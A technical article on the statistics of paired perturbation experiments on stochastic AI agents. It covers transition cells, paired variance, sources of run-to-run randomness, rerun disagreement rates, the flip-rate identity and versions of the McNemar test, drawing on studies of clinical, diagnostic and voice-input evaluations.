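# Statistical inference for paired perturbation experiments on stochastic AI agents

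## The paired design, its four outcome cells and the sources of randomness

In a paired perturbation experiment, an evaluator runs an AI agent on a set of tasks, changes one thing about its setup, and runs it on the same tasks again to find out whether the change mattered. The change may be a reworded instruction, a faulty tool, a security defence or a different configuration file. The difference between the two scores is not enough to tell whether it mattered, because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time with nothing changed.

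An agent here is a language model run in a loop. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) divides the loop into steps. A program assembles a context from the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material and the available tools. The model generates text from that context, and the program parses the text into an action, such as a database query or a code edit. The environment returns an observation, which goes into the next context. A *task* is one benchmark item. A *run* is one attempt at one task under one condition, and a *full run* is one attempt at every task. A grader marks each run pass or fail. The *baseline* is the unchanged setup, and the *perturbed condition* is the same setup with one deliberate change.

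*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Apple, consists of 258 tasks in simulated phone apps. In one task, the agent reads numbers off product images, works out how many items to buy and adapts when the user changes plans. A second language model plays the user, and a third grades the result. The agent model GPT-5.4 passed 29.1% of the tasks with reasoning off and 41.5% of the same tasks on the high reasoning setting, a net gain of 32 tasks (12.4 points). The same percentages would result if high reasoning turned 32 failures into passes and no passes into failures, or if it turned 70 failures into passes and 38 passes into failures.

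### The four transition cells

Each task has a baseline outcome and a perturbed outcome, so it falls into one of four *transition cells*. Here is a constructed example with 100 tasks.

| | Perturbed: pass | Perturbed: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline: pass** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Baseline: fail** | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| **Total** | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The *paired difference* is the perturbed pass rate minus the baseline pass rate, here 54% − 60% = −6 points. The perturbed pass rate is (50 + 4)/100 and the baseline pass rate is (50 + 10)/100, so the 50 tasks that pass both times cancel. With N tasks in general:

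paired difference = (fail to pass − pass to fail) / N

The tasks that fail both times also drop out. Only the 14 *discordant pairs*, the tasks whose outcome differs between the two runs, provide evidence about the direction of the effect. Evaluators also call a discordant pair a *flip*, and the *flip rate* here is 14%. The other 86 tasks only add to N, the total number of tasks.

### What pairing gains

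To find out how much the paired difference would vary by chance, score each task +1 if it moves from fail to pass, −1 if it moves from pass to fail, and 0 otherwise. The paired difference is the mean of these scores. The variance of a score is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and since every flip has a square of 1, the mean of the squares is simply the flip rate. Dividing by N gives the variance of the mean:

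variance of the paired difference = [flip rate − (paired difference)²] / N

In the example, this variance is (0.14 − 0.0036)/100 = 0.001364. Its square root, the *standard error*, is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, here 3.7 percentage points.

If the evaluator had used two separate sets of 100 tasks and found the same two pass rates, the rates would be independent and their variances would add. The variance of the difference would be 0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.54 × 0.46/100 = 0.004884, which gives a standard error of 7.0 points. Pairing roughly halves the standard error, and the unpaired design would need about 3.6 times as many tasks per condition to match the paired design's precision.

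Pairing reduces the variance more when the same tasks tend to pass under both conditions. The paired variance is the unpaired variance minus 2 × covariance/N, where the covariance is the share of tasks that pass both times minus the product of the two pass rates (0.50 − 0.60 × 0.54 = 0.176). If 32 tasks had passed both times, 28 had gone from pass to fail, 22 had gone from fail to pass and 18 had failed both times, the pass rates would still be 60% and 54%. But half the tasks would have flipped, the standard error would be 7.0 points, and pairing would not have reduced it.

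A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. In the first example, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate give roughly −13 to +1 points. A *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the perturbation had no effect; it is about 0.10 here. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size. The interval and p-value rely on the Central Limit Theorem, by which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 14 flips, an exact test is safer.

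*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is an early statement of these methods for language-model evaluations. The mathematics is much older, and *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for the same calculations, describes every routine in it as decades old. Miller's contribution was to treat an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are a sample from a larger, unseen population, and to derive the paired variance, a correction for related questions and a sample-size formula from that assumption. If two models' expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and there is no run-to-run noise, pairing cuts the variance by a third.

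Pairing yields similar gains on real benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the accuracy gap needed to reach a p-value of 0.05 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models near 50% accuracy. The gap is 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2 to 4 for a paired one that also averages over many runs. Wang compared different models. An agent and a slightly altered copy of it should be more similar in which tasks they find hard, so pairing should help more in a perturbation experiment.

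Miller's correction for related questions can undo much of that gain. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. The usual formula treats the questions as independent and gives a standard error of 0.44. The *clustered* standard error, which also adds the products of deviations within each passage, is 1.34, about three times as large. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. The *independent unit* is therefore the largest group of outcomes that share a source of variation, which is a passage in DROP and perhaps, for agents, a family of tasks built from one template. Miller's clustered formula also applies to paired differences, with each question's difference in place of its score.

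### Where randomness enters

Token sampling is the most familiar source of randomness. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoder draws one. The *temperature* setting controls how much the draws vary; at temperature 0 the decoder always takes the most probable token. A single different token changes the context for everything after it, and in an agent it can lead to a different search query or code edit. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that the first differing token in pairs of runs typically came almost immediately after the shared prompt. At temperature 0 the runs still diverged, but much later. On one software task, two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens before diverging.

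Outputs can vary even at temperature 0 because computers round numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation in ordinary model serving to batching, and rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size depends on the load. The order of additions changes with the batch size, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found differing outputs at temperature 0 across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

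The effect of run-to-run randomness on a total score can be small. *MemCode* (2026), a study of long-term memory for agents, repeated one evaluation of 1,540 questions six times at temperature 0, and the highest and lowest totals differed by 13 questions, or 0.84 percentage points. But gains and losses on individual questions cancel in the totals, as they do in the paired difference, so many more than 13 questions may have changed outcome.

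Evaluators who host their own model can remove this source with deterministic serving, but it is slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Users of a commercial service cannot remove it, and the provider may also update the model without notice. An update between the baseline and the perturbed runs would bias the comparison, and more runs would not remove that bias. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning agents, ran both methods in each comparison on the same day and fixed the model version where the provider allowed it.

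Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise, as Miller shows with a true/false test. Suppose the model's success probabilities on the questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The choice of questions then contributes a variance of 1/12, and the randomness in the answers contributes 1/6. At temperature 0, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. This removes the randomness in the answers but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, which equals the old total, and averaging over repeated runs can no longer reduce it. The expected score may also change.

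The environment varies independently of the model: web pages change, databases are updated and services time out. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list latency, rate limits and retry rules among the sources of randomness. Their experiments counted any query that exceeded 120 seconds as wrong, so delays at the provider can lower the pass rate. To isolate variation from the model, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input.

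A language model that plays the user adds its own variation. In the Apple benchmark, the simulated user follows a script but phrases its messages freely and reacts to the agent. A grading model judged that the simulated user had failed in its role in 30 of the 258 tasks when the agent was Claude 4.5 Opus and in 72 when it was GLM 4.6V. These counts are rough because the grader agreed only weakly with a human annotator, but they suggest that the simulated user's behavior depends on the agent. A perturbation could therefore change the user's behavior as well as the agent's.

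The grader is the last source of randomness. Ma and colleagues graded the same recorded runs three times and found standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6, another agent model. Three complete reruns, with a fresh environment, user and agent, gave 1.21 and 0.70. For Kimi, grading alone appears noisier than the full process, which includes grading. Three repetitions are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and these figures don't establish how much of the noise comes from the grader and how much from the agent, but they do show that grading noise is large enough to matter.

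### Why a shared seed does not share the luck

A *seed* is the number that starts a pseudo-random number generator, the algorithm that supplies the draws for token sampling. Using the same seed in both conditions seems like a way to give them the same random draws, so that only the perturbation differs. Simulation researchers call this technique *common random numbers*. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that disease simulations needed up to ten thousand times fewer repetitions for the same standard error when each event received the same draw in both scenarios.

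Using the same seed does not by itself achieve that alignment. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, use a placebo vaccine to illustrate the problem. A generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers, and each draw takes the next one. The placebo scenario needs one extra draw per vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. The placebo never works, so the simulated epidemic should not change. But after the extra draws, all later events, such as recovery times and contacts, use different numbers than in the baseline.

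This problem is worse for an agent. The perturbation alters the token probabilities, so the same draw can select a different token. If the perturbed agent then writes a tool call three tokens longer than the baseline agent's, each later draw is used for a different decision. After a few steps, the two runs may have no matching decisions left. For example, the baseline agent may be searching files while the perturbed agent asks the user a question. Buffalo and colleagues propose tying each draw to a named event, but this works only for events that occur in both scenarios. A seed also doesn't control the rest of the system. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, it cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout.

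Once the task is fixed, the evaluator should normally treat the baseline run and the perturbed run as independent. The covariance that makes pairing worthwhile comes from the tasks, some of which are easy in both conditions and some hard in both. There is no reason to match the third baseline run with the third perturbed run. Wang treats the runs of a task as interchangeable and derives estimates that use every combination. If a seed sets the starting state of the environment, both runs begin from the same state, so the seed is in effect part of the task.

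### These tasks, or tasks like them

Whether the perturbation mattered is really two questions. *Fixed-benchmark inference* asks about these tasks only, and its uncertainty comes from the runs. *Task-population inference* asks about tasks like these, so the choice of tasks adds uncertainty of its own. Let each task have a *success probability* in each condition, the chance that the agent passes it over repeated runs: p₀ at baseline and p₁ under the perturbation. With K independent runs per condition on each of N independent tasks:

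fixed-benchmark variance = average of [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (K × N)

task-population variance = fixed-benchmark variance + (variance of p₁ − p₀ across tasks) / N

More runs shrink the first quantity towards zero. The added term in the second quantity reflects how much the perturbation's effect varies between tasks, and only adding tasks reduces it.

The gap is largest for an agent that gives the same result on every run. If the 100-task example came from such an agent, the perturbation reduced the number of solved tasks on this benchmark by exactly six, with no uncertainty. For similar tasks in general, the estimated effect is −6 percentage points with a standard error of 3.7, so the true effect could well be zero.

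The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction in a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator. Wang is stricter and accepts the fixed-benchmark view only where the specific questions themselves matter, as in a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems. That seems too narrow for perturbation experiments, because a company that checks an update against its own regression tests has good reason to ask about those tests alone. However, a researcher who concludes that a certain defence makes agents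 less capable is making a claim about tasks nobody has run, and needs the wider interval.

With one run per condition, the data cannot separate the two variances. The standard error of 3.7 points covers both sources, so it suits a claim about the task population but is generally too wide for a claim about the benchmark. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) ran each configuration once per software bug in its main experiment and applied the McNemar test, which checks whether discordant pairs fall more often in one direction than in the other. The paper notes that the test does not measure how much a repeated run would differ, and it adds repeat runs to measure this.

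For T runs on each of n tasks, Mustahsan and colleagues give the standard error of a pass rate μ as the square root of μ(1 − μ)/(Tn), which treats all Tn outcomes as independent. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. With 100 tasks, ten runs each and success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The correct standard error is 1.3 points for the fixed benchmark and 3.2 points for the task population. The pooled interval is therefore somewhat too wide for the fixed benchmark and half as wide as it should be for the task population.

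## Flips without any perturbation: repeated runs of clinical agents

A fairness audit of a medical agent is a paired perturbation experiment. The auditor gives the agent a patient's case, changes only a demographic detail such as race or insurance, and counts how often the agent's decision flips. Some of these flips would have happened without the change. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how many by repeatedly running identical cases.

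The researchers used sixteen vignettes, short descriptions of invented patients. In each run the agent rated the patient's urgency, ordered tests, received prepared results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed drugs and wrote up the case. They scored six yes-or-no decisions per run and ran every vignette ten times, which took 800 model calls. These decisions have no right answer attached, but the arithmetic is the same as for pass and fail, with "yes" in place of "pass".

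Ten runs can form 45 different pairs. With sixteen vignettes and six decisions, that makes 4,320 comparisons, and the two runs disagreed in 374 of them, or 8.7%. This is the *rerun disagreement rate*, the share of tasks whose outcome differs between two runs of the same condition. Bellibatlu and colleagues call it the instability floor. It varied eightfold between decisions:

| Decision | Differing pairs, of 720 | Rerun disagreement |
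|---|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 16 | 2.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 18 | 2.5% |
| Refer to a specialist or service | 54 | 7.5% |
| Rate as high urgency | 55 | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 102 | 14.2% |
| Advise caution about controlled substances | 129 | 17.9% |

The disagreement in the last row may partly reflect a vague question, because the prompt gave the agent no criteria for when caution was due. Without that decision, the overall disagreement rate is 6.8%. All 374 differences came from 21 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, and the other 75 had the same result in all ten runs.

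The calling software reported the model behind these figures as Claude Haiku 4.5, and nobody recorded the sampling settings. Overall rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% (Qwen3 4B) to 23.7% (Phi-3 Mini), and these two are the smallest models of known size in the panel. The models ran at different default settings, so the differences in rates may reflect the settings as well as the models. Still, evaluators clearly can't assume that a rate measured on someone else's agent applies to their own.

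### Estimating the rate from repeated runs

Suppose the agent passes a task in k of R runs. Each of the k passes forms a differing pair with each of the R − k failures, and there are R(R − 1)/2 pairs in total:

estimated rerun disagreement for one task = k(R − k) / [R(R − 1)/2]

With three passes in ten runs, 21 of the 45 pairs of runs differ, or 47%. Averaging this share over tasks gives the rate for the benchmark. For each task, the share is an unbiased estimate of 2p(1 − p), where p is the task's success probability. Substituting the observed pass rate for p would give 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, which is too low on average by a factor of (R − 1)/R, where R is the number of runs per task. With two runs per task, the benchmark rate is the share of tasks on which the runs differ.

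The 45 pairs for a task share only ten runs, so they are far from independent. Treating all 4,320 comparisons as independent would give a 95% interval of about 7.8% to 9.5%. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead resampled whole vignettes and got an interval of 5.6% to 11.7%. An earlier attempt with four vignettes had given an estimate of 13.6%. After six runs per vignette, the models seemed to form two clusters according to which decisions were least stable, but the clusters disappeared after four more runs for five of the six models.

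Some studies report the share of tasks whose outcome changed at least once across all the reruns. That share grows with the number of reruns. A task with a success probability of 0.1 has a rerun disagreement rate of 18% however often it runs, but the chance of seeing both outcomes is 41% in five runs and 65% in ten. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for agents that file orders in a simulated hospital record system. The study ran 50 tasks five times each. With Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.7, the agent placed an order at least once in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between at least two of the five runs. On average, 78% of the pairs of runs differed.

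In 22 of those 43 tasks, the benchmark marked every run as a failure. Pass-or-fail disagreement can therefore be low even when the agent's behavior varies a good deal. This matters if the perturbation is supposed to affect which drug the agent orders, but not if the evaluator cares only about the score.

The rerun disagreement rate also gives the run-to-run error in a total score. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), half of that task's disagreement rate. The score on a full run of N independent tasks therefore has a standard error from run noise of √(disagreement rate / (2N)). With a disagreement rate of 8.7% and 100 tasks, this is 2.1 percentage points. Estimating this error from the standard deviation of several total scores discards most of the data. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate from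 total scores was about 500 times as variable as the estimate from repeats within each question.

### What temperature 0 and majority voting change

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran four models on their own computer, where they could set the temperature. At temperature 0, three of them gave identical decisions in all five reruns, and Phi-3 Mini's disagreement rate fell from 23.8% to 2.7% on the vignettes with complete data. Decisions from gpt-oss-20b, a model hosted by a commercial provider, still differed between runs in 22 of 960 comparisons (2.3%) at temperature 0, compared with about 10% at temperature 1. The record-system study points to the same cause as the batching work described earlier. On a local machine that served one request at a time, the text was always the same at temperature 0, but with other traffic on the machine, four of twelve test settings produced more than one answer.

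Majority voting takes the most common decision from several runs as the agent's answer. For the main model, disagreement fell from 8.7% with single runs to 6.3% with votes of three and 5.3% with votes of five, the last a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). A few votes reduce disagreement substantially when the agent strongly favors one answer, but hardly at all when it is almost evenly split. If the probability of "yes" is 0.2, two single runs disagree 32% of the time and two five-run majorities 11% of the time. If it is 0.5, the majorities disagree half the time, as single runs do.

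Taking a five-run vote and setting the temperature to 0 both change the agent under test. If users will get single runs at the default temperature, disagreement measured with either method does not describe the agent they will use.

### The expected flip rate

The rerun disagreement rate has an exact relation to the flip rate in a perturbation experiment. Take one task with success probability p₀ at baseline and p₁ under the perturbation, and run it once in each condition. The chances of the two kinds of flip add up:

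expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

Two baseline runs disagree with probability 2p₀(1 − p₀), and two perturbed runs with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁). The mean of these two rates is:

mean rerun disagreement = p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p₀² − 2p₀p₁ + p₁², which is (p₁ − p₀)². So:

**expected flip rate = mean rerun disagreement of the two conditions + (p₁ − p₀)²**

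For example, if the perturbation raises the success probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected flip rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Rerun disagreement is 0.32 at baseline and 0.42 under the perturbation, with a mean of 0.37. Adding the squared effect, 0.1² = 0.01, to this mean gives the expected flip rate of 0.38.

Here the perturbation makes the agent succeed 50% more often but adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. With 500 such tasks, the standard error of the flip rate is about 2.2 points, so the one-point increase is too small to detect. The paired difference in success rate is 10 points with a standard error of 2.7, so it is easy to detect. A flip rate no higher than rerun disagreement is therefore not evidence that the perturbation had no effect.

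The excess averaged over a benchmark is the mean of the squared effects, which equals the square of the average effect plus the variance of the effects across tasks. It can be large even when the average effect is zero, if the perturbation helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

The identity requires rerun disagreement from both conditions. If the evaluator reruns only the baseline, the expected gap between the flip rate and the baseline's own disagreement is (p₁ − p₀)(1 − 2p₀), which can be negative. For example, if the perturbation raises a success probability from 0.7 to 0.8, the expected flip rate is 38%, but two baseline runs disagree 42% of the time. The flip rate falls below the noise level because the perturbation has a real effect, which makes the agent more consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran only the baseline in their main experiment, but they recommend running both conditions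 several times on the same cases, in random order, so that changes at the provider don't fall on one condition only.

On a fully deterministic system at temperature 0, every flip is a real effect of the perturbation, but the flip rate misses changes in probability that don't change the output. If the decoder picks the more probable of two outcomes, raising one outcome's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 never causes a flip, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 always does.

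### Flips have a direction

A flip count also combines changes in opposite directions. In the example where the pass probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, 24% of tasks are expected to go from fail to pass and 14% from pass to fail. If the probability fell from 0.3 to 0.2 instead, those two percentages would swap and the flip rate would still be 38%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases with one run per condition, using probabilities they had observed in their main model. The average flip rate was 7.8% with no effect, 12.2% when every case shifted upwards by about 10 points, and 11.7% when half the cases shifted up and half down. The flip rate alone barely distinguishes the two kinds of shift. A McNemar test detected the uniform shift in 94% of simulations but the mixed shift in only 5%, which is about its false-positive rate. The mixed shift has no overall direction for the test to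 detect, but the perturbation still changed the agent's behavior on every case. Detecting that change requires repeated runs of each task in both conditions.

Their small pilot shows how easily, without reruns, an auditor could mistake run-to-run variation for bias. It covered four vignettes with six decisions each, or 24 outcomes per patient description. Changing the patient from the reference description to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, flipped six of the 24, but repeating the reference description character for character flipped five. Four other demographic comparisons each flipped between zero and four. The pilot had far too few cases to rule out bias. The rerun comparison was also not exact, because the researchers had reissued one prompt in the reference condition with extra wording.

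### A comparison in which the true effect is zero

Researchers rarely know the true effect of a change to an agent, but *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a case where they do. The system suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases. A conventional program lists 30 candidate diseases, and a language-model agent, the Diagnostician, ranks them. Three other agents then check the top candidate, propose a follow-up finding and write a summary. These three run after the ranking is final, so changing them cannot affect it.

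Chen removed each of the three in turn and reran the whole system on 624 patients, once with a list of ten candidates and once with 30. The score was the share of patients whose correct diagnosis came first. None of the removals has a true effect on that score, but the measured effects ranged from −1.76 to +2.40 percentage points because each rerun called the Diagnostician again at temperature 0.3 and its new answers changed the ranking.

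None of the six differences was significant. The largest, +2.40 points when the summary writer was removed, had a p-value of 0.063. Someone who didn't know how the system's components were connected might well have concluded that writing summaries made the diagnoses worse.

When Chen removed the checking agent from the 30-candidate system, the outcome changed for 57 of the 624 patients, or 9.1%. The net change was −1.76 points, so the correct candidate dropped out of first place for 34 patients and moved into it for 23. If the removal had no real effect, the standard error of the paired difference would be √(0.091/624), or 1.2 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 2.4 points or more in about one comparison in twenty. The observed range is close to what chance predicts for six comparisons, although the three at each list length are not independent because they share a reference run.

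This kind of control is easy to run, and more evaluators could use it. An evaluator can remove a part that cannot affect the score, or just rerun the baseline, and then follow the same steps as in the real experiment to see what results they produce when there is no effect.

### A noise audit with mismatched units

Rerun disagreement can be much lower on simpler tasks. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran three hosted models ten times at temperature 0 on 150 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model turns a request into the right software function calls. Between one and four of the 150 items ever changed outcome.

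They then altered the prompt in four ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools, and ran each version five times. Accuracy changed by at most two points. Their main result is that the typical variation from rewording was 11 to 58 times as large as the variation from rerunning, and they advise using computing time for rewordings instead of extra reruns.

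Most of that ratio comes from a mismatch of units. The rerun figures are standard deviations of differences in the total score over 150 items, while the rewording figures are for differences on single items. Averaging over 150 independent items shrinks a standard deviation by a factor of √150, about 12, so a ratio of roughly 12 would appear even if rewording did nothing.

An appendix gives the rerun variation per item, which allows a fair comparison. Because the average difference is close to zero, squaring the standard deviation gives approximately the share of items that differ:

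| Model | Items that ever changed in ten reruns | Rerun disagreement | Typical flip rate between two rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 150 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 of 150 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 150 | 0.1% | 2.7% |

For the 70B model, a typical pair of rewordings disagrees no more often than two runs of the same prompt. For the other two models, the flip rate is well above rerun disagreement, and the small Llama model seems sensitive to wording. Because accuracy barely moved, the flips must have gone in both directions. The rerun figures come only from the original prompt, so part of the excess could be extra run-to-run noise in the reworded versions.

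The advice to skip reruns may suit this benchmark, where the model answers a single request at temperature 0, but it would be bad advice for the clinical agent or the diagnosis system, which had disagreement rates near 9%. Chen and colleagues warn against extending their results to agents that work through many steps.

### Splitting variance between tasks and runs

A rerun disagreement rate of 2% means something different for an agent that passes half its tasks than for one that passes 2% of them, because runs can't disagree often when nearly all of them fail. The *intraclass correlation* adjusts for this by measuring the share of variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting it alongside accuracy for agents.

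For pass-or-fail outcomes it follows directly from the quantities above. With an average success probability of p̄, the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄). The part due to runs is half the rerun disagreement rate. Therefore:

intraclass correlation = 1 − rerun disagreement / [2p̄(1 − p̄)]

The denominator is the disagreement rate that would result if every task had the same success probability. In the clinical study, disagreement about opioids was 5% of that rate, an intraclass correlation of 0.95, so nearly all the variation came from differences between patients. Disagreement on the vague question, controlled-substance caution, was still much higher after this adjustment, at 42% (a correlation of 0.58).

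Researchers can also use the intraclass correlation to predict how much pairing will help before they run the perturbed condition. It is the expected correlation between two runs across tasks, and if the perturbation has no effect, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by that fraction. If the correlation is 0.75, a paired experiment needs a quarter as many tasks as an unpaired one.

The intraclass correlation can mislead as a measure of consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. GPT-4o with web search had an intraclass correlation of 0.304 on the hardest level, which they interpret as highly unpredictable behavior. GPT-5 had 0.774 on the easiest level, which they treat as good. But GPT-4o passed only 6.6% of the hard questions, so its outcomes had little variance of any kind. The formula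 gives it a rerun disagreement rate of about 9%, slightly lower than the rate of about 11% for GPT-5, which passed 62.3% of the easy questions.

For the same reason, they seem mistaken to propose trusting an accuracy gain only if the intraclass correlation also rises. The correlation depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, so the same agent can get a different value on different tasks. The rerun disagreement rate is more direct for a perturbation experiment because it is the quantity used in the flip-rate identity.

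Their estimator is also too high when there are few runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest level, it gave 0.648 with two runs per question and 0.561 with 64. The estimator uses the variance of the observed task averages as the between-task variance, but with T runs per task, that variance also includes run noise equal to the within-task variance divided by T. Subtracting that amount removes most of the bias. Calculating the rerun disagreement rate first, with the pair-counting formula, avoids the problem.

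## One run per condition: McNemar tests in a study of voice and keyboard input

Many evaluators run each task only once in each condition, and they usually compare the conditions with the McNemar test. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to study how typing errors and speech transcription affect language models. The models answered single questions without tools, so they were not agents in the full sense, but the paired design is the same.

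The questions came from six benchmarks, of which three test school arithmetic, one tests Python programming and two are multiple choice. The researchers altered each question in 17 ways. Eleven alterations imitate spoken input, such as a rambling version with "um" and false starts, or the short text that a dictation tool might make of it. The other six introduce typing errors, such as a neighbouring key or a missing space. Five open models answered the original and altered questions under each of five seeds, giving about 550,000 answers, including those for two control alterations. Each seed determines which 200 questions are used from each benchmark and the exact wording of the spoken versions. The programming benchmark has only 164 problems, so every seed uses all of them.

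The table gives the average change in accuracy for some of the alterations, in percentage points:

| Alteration | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual speech | −5.7 | −6.2 | −1.6 |
| Prepared speech | −2.6 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| Speech compressed by a dictation tool | −26.3 | −14.4 | −1.3 |
| "Um" and "like" added to the written text | −3.4 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
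| Words swapped for homophones | −1.0 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Neighbouring key | −4.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Missing space | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |

Speech generally reduced performance more than typing errors did on arithmetic and programming, but not on multiple choice. The large effect of compression is partly an artefact of changes to the questions' meaning. A language-model judge found that only 73% of the compressed questions kept their original meaning. On those questions, the average relative loss across benchmarks was 14.9%, compared with 24.1% on all compressed questions.

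Scoring the same unaltered questions twice flipped 7.5% of the outcomes, even though the models ran at temperature 0. The paper attributes the flips to batching and the order of additions, but it also argues that running at temperature 0 lets a matched pair isolate the perturbation from sampling noise. With 200 questions per seed, flips at this rate give the paired difference from one seed a standard error of √(0.075/200), or 1.9 points. The homophone results on the three arithmetic benchmarks had a standard deviation of 1.9 to 2.3 points across models and seeds, about what reruns alone would produce.

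### Versions of the McNemar test

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) explains the test with a constructed example of 20 tasks. Seven pass in both conditions and four fail in both. Eight go from fail to pass (*fixes*) and one goes from pass to fail (a *break*). The paired difference is (8 − 1)/20, or 35 percentage points.

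If the perturbation has no effect, each of the nine discordant pairs is equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a fair coin toss. The *exact* test's p-value is the probability that nine tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1. Of the 512 possible sequences, 20 do (1 with no heads, 9 with one head, 9 with eight and 1 with nine), so p = 20/512 = 0.039.

McNemar's original version from 1947 replaces the coin tosses with a smooth approximation, the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom:

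chi-square = (fixes − breaks)² / (fixes + breaks) = 49/9 = 5.44, so p = 0.020

The *continuity correction* subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring, which brings the approximation closer to the exact test. The statistic falls to 36/9 = 4.00 and p rises to 0.046.

The *mid-p* test counts only half the probability of the observed split. Of the 20 sequences included in the exact p-value, 18 are splits of 8 to 1 in either direction. Subtracting half of those 18 gives p = (20 − 9)/512 = 0.021.

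*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often each version of the test gives a false positive at the 5% level, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs.

| Version | p-value for 8 against 1 | Average false-positive rate | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.020 | 4.3% | 5.37% |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.046 | 1.9% | 3.57% |
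| Exact | 0.039 | 2.0% | 3.67% |
| Mid-p | 0.021 | 3.5% | 4.95% |

The exact test's false-positive rate never exceeds 5%, but it is usually much lower because only a few p-values are possible. With nine discordant pairs, a split of 8 to 1 gives a p-value of 0.039 and a split of 7 to 2 gives 0.18, so the false-positive rate is 3.9%. With 10 to 30 tasks, the rate averaged only 0.9% across the scenarios. That average gives a lot of weight to pass rates near 0 or 1, where flips are rare, so a typical experiment should come closer to 5%. The continuity-corrected test is just as strict but doesn't guarantee a rate of at most 5%, and Fagerland and colleagues recommend neither test.

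The plain chi-square test is slightly too lenient. Its false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. This happened in 52% of the scenarios with 65 to 100 pairs but only 4% of those with 10 to 30, even though textbooks traditionally recommend this test for large samples and the exact test for small ones.

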